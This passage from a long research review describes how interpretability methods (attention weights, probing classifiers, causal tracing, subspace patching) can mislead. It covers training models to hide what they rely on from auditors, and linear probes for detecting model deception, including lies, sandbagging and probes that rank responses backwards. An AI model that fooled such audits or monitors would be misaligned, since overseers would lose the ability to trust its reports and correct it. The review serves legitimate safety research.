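The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about which words matter.

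That seems right, but it is a claim more about the data than about the LSTM. On full film reviews the adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original, even though its attention weights reduced the simple network's score to 0.700. The adversary must have got its information by some route that its attention weights don't show. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that on all four datasets they could train adversaries that matched the original's F1 with substantially different attention, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

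### Changing the weights or changing the network

Editing a trained network's attention weights tests something different from training a new network to have other attention weights. The edit intervenes on the network that someone wants to explain. It shows that, with the same h_t, the last layer would have given nearly the same answer from a different mixture, so a high weight on "waste" does not establish that the network needed that position. But the attention step would never have produced the substitute weights for that text. The search for substitutes also starts afresh for each text, so there may be no single network that produces all of them.

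Training removes this freedom because one set of parameters has to produce both the predictions and the unusual weights for every text. A successful adversary therefore shows that two working networks can make similar predictions with different attention weights, but not that the original's weights were misleading. The adversary may process text differently, so each network's weights could accurately describe that network.

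However, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed a month later, in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, that such networks are a serious problem for auditors. They chose words that a model should not appear to use and added a penalty to its training loss, −λ log(1 − m), where m is the total attention on those words. In one task, the model had to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, which they had skewed so that gender was a useful clue. An LSTM was right 96.4% of the time, or 93.3% when the gendered words were removed. With the penalty, its attention on those words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, and its accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

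Three graduate students then looked at predictions with the attention highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They also rated the manipulated explanations almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). Three people are a very small sample, but the model results alone are enough to rule out attention weights as evidence when the developer has a reason to hide something.

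Pruthi and colleagues also found out how the models did it. In a related task, where pronouns determined the right answer, they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training. The LSTM was still right more than 99% of the time, because it had already copied the information to neighbouring words. A model without context could not do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead learned larger vectors for the pronouns, so that even a tiny attention weight on them made a difference. BERT was just as easy to manipulate. The method sometimes failed, as on a sentiment task with irrelevant sentences added, where the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

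### One question becomes several

By this point the two sides agreed on most of the experimental facts but disagreed about what would count as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg traced this to unstated assumptions. The search for substitute weights rests on the assumption that a model's explanations should be similar when its inputs and decisions are similar. Training an adversary relies on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them alike. The second assumption is doubtful, given that Pruthi and colleagues found different routes to the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter had observed that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of rival explanations is no objection, and that researchers would then have to test it on people.

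The goal of most papers in the debate was to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone needed attention for this. Input attribution methods, such as gradients, are designed for the task and follow the whole calculation from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle. Gradients also take about one line of code to compute, and researchers who judge attention by its agreement with gradients might as well use the gradients.

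This is a strong argument against the heat map, but it overstates how safe the alternative is. As the saliency dispute had shown, some attribution methods barely depend on what the network has learned, and attribution methods often give conflicting results. According to the survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), *Order in the Court* (2021) found only slight agreement among several such methods and attention, and concluded that agreement should not be used as a test. The low correlations, the one result that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted without reservation, were therefore weaker evidence than either side had supposed.

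The answer also depends on the task. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the conflicting results were compatible. In a classifier that reads a single text, attention acts much like a gate on each word, and changing it has little effect. In translation, or when a model compares two sentences, changing the learned weights makes performance considerably worse. The translation experiments by Pruthi and colleagues partly support this. Equal weights lowered the quality score (BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation) from 24.4 to 18.5. But a model can need attention without using it as a reader would expect. One trained to attend elsewhere still scored 23.7, even though its attention on the matching source words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%.

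Bibal and colleagues found that most contributions used one or two tasks and different models, which made them hard to compare. They also described attempts to make attention weights better explanations. One approach was to train LSTMs to keep the hidden states h_t of different words distinct, which directly addresses the mixing problem. Another was to train the weights to match words that people had marked as important, which should make the weights more plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

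### Where a head reads, and what it moves

In transformers, researchers gradually stopped asking whether attention weights explain a prediction and began to treat them as one part of a mechanism. For an attention head, let x_i be the residual stream at token i. Leaving out rescaling and some details of position, the head computes

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

output(i) = Σⱼ α_ij W_OV x_j

where the weights α_ij are the softmax of the scores for token i. The matrix W_QK (for query and key) determines which tokens the head reads from, and W_OV (for output and value) determines what it copies from them. A high weight reveals that the head read from token j. It does not reveal what the head copied, why it chose that token, or whether later layers used the result. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of explanatory notes that cites a 2021 framework by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues,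 describes how heads build on one another: one head can write information that changes where a later head reads.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied why an attention head chooses a token. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier method could show only that the model had attended to the first "Sally", which they called "not a useful explanation". Their new method uses sparse autoencoders to write the model's internal vector for each token as a sum of directions, called latents, that usually have a label in words. The attention score between two tokens is then a sum over pairs of latents, one from each token, plus a remainder. In this example, the heads responded to names in general and to names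 of aunts and uncles in particular.

They tested this by removing the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" from what the relevant heads could match at "Sally". The model then stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to alter about 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate. The method explains attention scores better than attention weights, since the softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores, and a token may get a high weight only because the others scored badly.

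Other groups have worked on the same problem without a ready-made dictionary. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, looked for the few directions that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into interpretable parts and measures how much of each score those parts leave unexplained.

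*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading attention weights can be on their own. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and another head had already written information about Zambia at the position of that "a". The first head tends to match places with places that don't belong with them. In 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them was actually foreign, the head attended most strongly from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the original passage, the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries it usually stayed higher, with a median of 0.27.

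A heat map would have highlighted the word "a", which correctly shows where the head read but doesn't explain why. Jain and Wallace had suspected the same problem in LSTMs, where the hidden state h_t contains information about more than the word at position t. Luger and colleagues could trace what the extra information at "a" was and which head had put it there, but they could not explain much of the reading head's behaviour on ordinary text. Their explanation also relies on the labels of latents, which are themselves disputed.

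### Verdict: narrowed, February 2019 to October 2020

The claim that attention weights show which words produced a prediction did not hold as a general rule. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave up the strongest version within six months, when they warned against treating attention as the one faithful account of a decision, and Vashishth and colleagues defended the claim only for certain tasks. By October 2020 Bastings and Filippova, on the critical side, treated the question as one of choosing the right tool, and accepted that attention was worth studying and could suit other purposes. After twenty months, both sides were working with the weaker claim that the weights show where a network reads from at one step, which sometimes coincides with what matters to the prediction.

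Researchers mostly abandoned what remained of the question. Nobody established how often attention heat maps mislead in models that no one has tampered with, and transformers have since replaced the LSTM classifiers that supplied most of the evidence. The argument continued on a smaller scale. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) noted that both original positions rested mainly on experiments. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) rejected the formal arguments against attention, but it defended only "efficient attention", a part extracted from the raw weights, in tasks where attention plays a role. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reflects the more common practice of using attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the heads.

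## Probing classifiers and control tasks

A probe, unlike attention weights, is a separate model that the researcher has to train. High accuracy may therefore reflect what the network has learned, or only what the probe has learned. The dispute over probing was first about how to tell these apart, and later about whether the network uses the information a probe finds.

### How to train a probe

Part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, is the standard example. The researcher runs sentences with known labels through a language model, keeps the model's weights fixed, and saves the activation h for each word. The probe learns to predict the labels from these activations, and the researcher measures its accuracy on new sentences. The simplest probe is linear:

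ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

Training determines the values of A and b, and ŷ gives a probability for each label. A multilayer probe adds one or two hidden layers, as in ŷ = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)), and can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses.

Suppose the probe labels 97% of the words correctly. Perhaps the model sorts words by part of speech, and the probe has found where it does so. But perhaps h only identifies the word, and the probe has learned from its training examples that "dog" is a noun. In that case, we learn very little about the model's grammar.

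The first warnings about probing classifiers came from tests on untrained networks. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) probed for ten properties of sentences in networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers. A probe could tell the tense of the main verb with 89.5% accuracy from an LSTM trained to translate English into French, and with 89.2% accuracy from one with random weights. Both networks received ready-made word vectors, and the verbs in a sentence mostly share a tense, so simply combining the vectors preserves much of the information about tense. Training improved accuracy more on whether the subject was singular or plural (90.3% against 85.8%), but reduced it on which of 1,000 words a sentence contained (58.3% against 88.8%).

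Four months later, Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that a probe predicted parts of speech from an untrained LSTM with accuracy only 3 percentage points below that of their best trained model. They suspected that the probe was memorising which tags went with which neighbouring words. When they gave the probe 1% of its usual training data, accuracy fell 2 points for the best trained model, but for the untrained one it fell below a baseline that always picks a word's most common tag. Probes also identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained network's activations than from those of any trained network. Training had taught the models some grammar, but probe accuracy with the full training data barely reflected it.

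### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the suspicion about memorising into a measurement. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a random tag from the same 45 tags as in the real task, in roughly the same proportions. The tag then stayed fixed, so if "dog" drew "preposition", every "dog" in every sentence counted as a preposition. A language model cannot have learned such labels in advance. The probe can learn them only by working out from h which word it is looking at and memorising that word's tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined

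selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of its word vectors. The results for the first layer, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
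| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher than the smaller one on the real grammatical labels, but more than 21 points higher on random labels. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, was the most popular way to regularise a probe, but it slightly lowered selectivity in these experiments. Dropout is meant to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy, and a probe that memorises words has no such gap here because a word like "dog" has the same random tag in the training and test sentences. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons worked much better, presumably because it leaves the probe less capacity to memorise each word's tag.

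Selectivity also cast doubt on evidence that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. Several studies had reported that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on the first layer. Hewitt and Liang reproduced the difference with linear probes (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the words, so a probe may do well there by recognising words and recalling their usual tags. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the work, Hewitt wrote that the result did not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question". He also advised caution about powerful probes, because people can train a network to classify a camera's images, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to classify them.

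### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. They defined the goal of probing as measuring how much an activation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Probing can be defined as measuring how much a representation reduces uncertainty about a linguistic property. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty, H(T), is about 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so a better probe gives a closer estimate, and restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. Under this definition, there is no difference between a probe that finds the grammar in a representation and one that learns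 the task.

The definition has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences also produce different activations, as they almost certainly do, nothing is lost either:

I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

An encrypted copy of the sentence would satisfy the same equation, so a perfect probe would measure only a fact about English, not about BERT.

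Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks for penalising memorisation, which they considered part of knowing a language. They objected, too, that control tasks give each word a fixed random tag, which removes the ambiguity of words like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang had found that the larger probe often mistook singular names ending in -s for plurals, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", and suspected that it was combining clues in ways the model did not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that larger probes make fewer mistakes overall, so they are less likely to mislead.

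Pimentel and colleagues' preferred control compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, BERT's activations left 0.16 bits less uncertainty about a word's part of speech than fastText's vectors did, or 4.4% of the total. BERT's estimated advantage was positive in only five of eleven languages and negative in the other six. In theory the advantage can't be negative, because an activation that identifies the word contains all the information in that word's fixed vector, so the probes had failed to extract information that was there. The difficulty of extraction therefore matters in practice, and Pimentel and colleagues recommended that future work define "ease of extraction" properly.

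A month earlier, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had proposed a way to measure it. In the paper's thought experiment, Alice knows the activations and the labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first few labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on them, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label that the probe predicts correctly and confidently takes almost none.

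Take 16 words that are each a noun or a verb. Without a probe, the labels cost 1 bit each, or 16 in all. In this invented example, the probe learns the real labels quickly and the random ones slowly:

| Words | Real labels: p | Bits | Random labels: p | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no probe yet | 2.0 | no probe yet | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
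| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 3.5 | | 7.5 |

Both probes eventually perform equally well, but the random labels take more than twice as many bits to encode because the probe needed more examples to learn them. The total number of bits, called the description length, therefore reflects both how well a probe performs and how hard the labels were to learn.

The same thing happened with ELMo's word vectors, where a large probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real grammatical ones (93.7%). Description length correctly favored the real labels, which took 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. It was also more stable. Retraining the probe from a different random starting point could reverse the ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy, but not by description length.

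By that measure the first layer was better after all, at 96,000 bits against 115,000 for the second. But random labels also took fewer bits in the first layer (515,000 against 717,000), which fits Hewitt and Liang's idea that words are easier to recognise there. Which layer is better at parts of speech therefore depends on whether to count the help a probe gets from recognising words.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the other two proposals. They showed algebraically that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' control have nearly the same error if both are measured in bits instead of accuracy and the randomisation is perfect. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz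 called this high agreement because it was similar to the correlation between accuracy and bits, but that correlation is also very low. Their practical advice, to use some control instead of the probe's score alone, does not depend on this result.

### From present to used

Even an ideal measure of how easily a probe can extract information would not show that the network uses it. In the tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, the probe detected tense in networks whose task tense could not help with. Memorised words could not explain this, because the verbs in the probe's test sentences never appeared in its training data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on the simplest network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still about the same whether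 or not the network's task could make use of tense.

They also trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, after inserting the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, although those networks did the task just as well. Networks with spare capacity apparently retain some information that the task doesn't require.

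Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by making the network forget. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed from the activations the directions that it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they let BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was originally about 94%, since in this version of the test it could see the words it had to predict. The results, in per cent, were:

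| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

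A probe found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing a property hurt BERT's word predictions, though six is a small sample.

The figures for grammatical relations are less convincing. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions, nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, so even random removal ruined the model's performance. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, targeted and random removal both left BERT with 4.67% accuracy. By their own rule, this is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

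Later methods removed information more precisely. *LEACE* (2023) introduced one that provably erases everything a linear probe could find. Erasing part-of-speech information had only a mild effect on BERT until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas probes do best in earlier layers. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the original experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). With the old procedure, random removal did more damage than removing grammatical relations or fine-grained part-of-speech categories. With two newer methods, removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy to 79.5% or 86.8%, depending on the method, while random removal left it near 94%. BERT does seem to use this information, but removing it lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points rather than the 87 found originally.

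### Probes for deception and harmful requests

More recently, researchers have trained probes to flag when a language model deceives someone or receives a harmful request. Such a probe can work even if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads. But a deception probe has to track deception itself, and it may instead learn something that usually accompanies deception in its training examples, such as a certain phrasing.

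Papers usually report AUROC (or AUC), the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), linear probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025 on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception held out from training. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues reported accuracy above 90% on arguments written by reasoning models, 70% to 80% for other models with more than 7 billion parameters, and chance accuracy for those with 1.5 billion. They also removed directions and retrained, as in amnesic probing, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that "encode deception". This procedure counts every direction from which a linear classifier can predict the label, so some may represent things that merely accompany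 deception.

A probe trained to detect deception may instead learn a correlate of it. Control tasks with random labels would not reveal this, because low selectivity shows that a probe is memorising, whereas a correlate of deception is a real pattern that even a small linear probe can learn. Researchers instead need test data in which deception and its correlates vary independently, similar to the datasets in which Ravichander and colleagues held the tense constant.

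Several studies have built such tests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) used a language model to rephrase instructions without changing their meaning, and concluded that probes for malicious input fail to generalise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on responses from personas at odds with the facts. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data. Some probes that their developers had presented as detecting deception had effectively learned to detect lies, and one trained on bare factual statements could struggle with chat conversations.

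In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attributed 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance to the choice of training instructions. A single universal probe improved the AUC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. They recommended that organisations decide which types of deception they are worried about and train probes for those.

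Scores well below 0.5 are more alarming than scores near it, because they mean that the probe ranks responses backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an average of 0.376 across four models after further training with rewards, although that training never targeted the probe. It also suggests why some probes fail. If a model always answers truthfully in the probe's training data, the probe cannot learn to distinguish the true answer from the answer the model is about to give. When the model later lies, the probe may score the lie as true. Probes trained only on truthful behaviour scored near zero at the final layer in such tests, and probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive behaviour scored 1.000. The experiment randomised the code for the answers so that a probe could not succeed by learning particular output words, which makes it the closest of these studies to a control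 task.

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained only on falsehoods about the context also detected models' falsehoods about themselves. On politically motivated falsehoods, the probes reached an AUC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. In a test of whether models admitted to following a cue, the probes matched or beat methods that involved only reading the model's output or asking it directly. They failed on one model trained to underperform deliberately at mathematics, with an AUC of 63%.

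Baselines and purpose-built test data have thus carried over from the older debate. Control tasks are still known, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) lists Hewitt and Liang's paper in its bibliography, but the main results are plain accuracies and AUROCs, with no score on random labels subtracted. This matters less than it did in 2019, because most of the probes are linear and memorising examples helps little with new kinds of deception. Running the same probe on an untrained network, the 2018 check, would be a more useful addition. If the probe could still separate honest from deceptive text, the wording alone would be enough to tell them apart.

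### Verdict: narrowed, September 2019 to February 2021

Researchers once took a successful probe as evidence that a network had learned a property and relied on it. They now accept only that the information is present in a form that a probe of that kind can extract. This change took seventeen months, counting from Hewitt and Liang's paper to the first public version of the review by Belinkov, who had worked on both sides of the dispute. Counting from Zhang and Bowman's warning adds a year. The journal version of the review appeared in 2022, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues simply cite it for the method's limitations.

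Researchers never agreed on how large a probe should be or on a single measure of how easily a probe can extract information. They also haven't settled whether deception probes track deception, and the answer so far varies with the training data and the kind of deception.

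## Activation patching: locating facts and the subspace illusion

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Amnesic probing deletes the information to test whether the network uses it. In activation patching, researchers instead copy an activation from one run of a network into another and see whether the output changes. Because this is an intervention, it avoids the main weakness of attention maps and probes. Researchers have still disagreed about what a successful patch shows, first about where language models store facts and also about single directions within a layer.

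### Restoring part of a damaged run

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing to look for stored facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the language model GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". They ran the model on such a sentence three times. In the clean run, they changed nothing and saved every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers representing the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), so that the model usually no longer predicted the right answer. In the third run, they added the same noise but restored one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the calculation continue.

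If p is the probability of the right answer in each run, the restored effect is

(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means that the activation recovers nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it recovers everything the noise destroyed. In one example with the Space Needle, p was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. An activation that brought it back to 0.5 would have a restored effect of 0.54. (Meng and colleagues reported only the top line of the fraction. The division, which makes different facts comparable, came later.)

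Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the sentence also had strong effects, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. At the subject's last token, restoring the contributions of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

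They tested this by editing the model's weights, with a method they called ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats the last matrix W of an MLP layer as a lookup table. A key k, the layer's internal activation at the subject's last token, identifies the subject, and Wk is what the layer retrieves for it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix to

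W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other entries as little as possible. On a set of deliberately false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% when the question was rephrased. Edits generalised best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

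### Does tracing predict where editing works?

The match held for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) whether it also held for individual facts. Researchers usually edited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, somewhere in layers 4 to 9, and the edits worked. Yet for many facts the restored effect peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing locates that fact.

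They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to insert a false answer, at nine different layers in turn. They scored each edit as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is now the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the model has become certain of it. For the same fact and layer they also computed the restored effect, putting back five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and keeping the highest value over all tokens.

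At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so facts with a strong tracing effect were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

That last comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every layer except the final one, so most of the variance probably comes from the final layer's failures, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several versions of the task. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it never added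 more than 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different way of locating facts.

The other four versions of the task were more favorable to tracing. The edit had to erase a fact in one, strengthen it in another, and in a third make the model give whatever answer it gave under noise. In the fourth, the edit had to make the model produce the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost exactly what tracing measures. Tracing did best on this version, adding about 3 points when the researchers edited by ordinary training. Even so, always picking an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

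Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, in the same paper that made the inference Hase and colleagues refuted. If that conjecture is right, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold the fact, and the match between tracing and editing was never good evidence that the layer already held it.

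They did not reject tracing altogether, because it had drawn attention to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. They concluded that tracing measures where a network carries information, whereas editing shows where someone can change its output.

### Verdict on tracing and editing: narrowed, January to November 2023

Researchers first used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, and therefore where to edit it. They now use it to find activations that carry information about the fact. Hase and colleagues thanked Meng and Bau for discussing the conclusions with them, and by November 2023 other researchers were treating the mismatch between tracing results and editing success as established and in need of explanation. That end date is less certain than those of the earlier disputes because it relies on third parties taking the result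 for granted.

Practice has been slower to change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (April 2024) looked for important activations in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and then took the safer course of measuring how well ROME worked at each layer. But six months later, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* still chose the layer to edit because causal tracing gave it the higher score. The choice mattered little because the network had only two layers.

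### A direction that carries nothing

Patching a whole layer swaps everything in it, while researchers often want to swap one piece of information. They can do this by patching a subspace, usually a single direction v of length 1. If h_A and h_B are the activations on inputs A and B, patching from A into B gives

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The result has the same component along v as h_A and is otherwise identical to h_B. Tigges and colleagues did this with their sentiment direction, swapping in the component from a review with the opposite sentiment.

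To find v, Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. The researcher names a variable that the network might compute, picks pairs of inputs that differ in it, and works out what the network should output if only that variable changed. DAS then adjusts v until patching along it produces those outputs. Because DAS is a trained model, like a probe, it raises the same old question of whether it finds structure in the network or creates it.

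*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) defines two kinds of direction in activation space. A direction is *disconnected* if changing the activation along it never affects the output. It is *dormant* if changing the activation along it could affect the output, but the activation hardly varies along it on normal inputs. Patching along a disconnected direction does nothing, and patching along a dormant one does almost nothing because the two inputs barely differ along it. The paper argues that patching along a mixture of the two can nevertheless change the output exactly as intended.

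Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units and multiplies them by fixed output weights:

h = (x, 0, x), w = (0, 2, 1), output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The first unit varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second has the largest weight but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third carries the signal. Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which involves only the first two units, and patch from an input x′ into x. The two activations differ along v by (x′ − x)/√2, so the patch adds half of x′ − x to each of the first two units:

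patched h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

output = 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the patch changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. This is the output the network would give for x′, even though the patch did not touch the third unit, which carries the signal. Instead, the patch used the difference in the first unit between the two inputs to activate the second unit. Replacing the first two units completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1. Patching part of a component can therefore change the output even when patching the whole component does not.

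### The same thing in GPT-2

To find the effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had worked out much of how the model chooses the name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups but seemed to play no significant part.

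They ran DAS twice to find a direction for the position of the repeated name, once inside this MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates, and measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. The preference is the difference between the two names' scores. A reduction of 0% means no change, and one above 100% means the model now tends to prefer the wrong name. They also counted how often the model gave the wrong name.

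| What they patched | Preference lost | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

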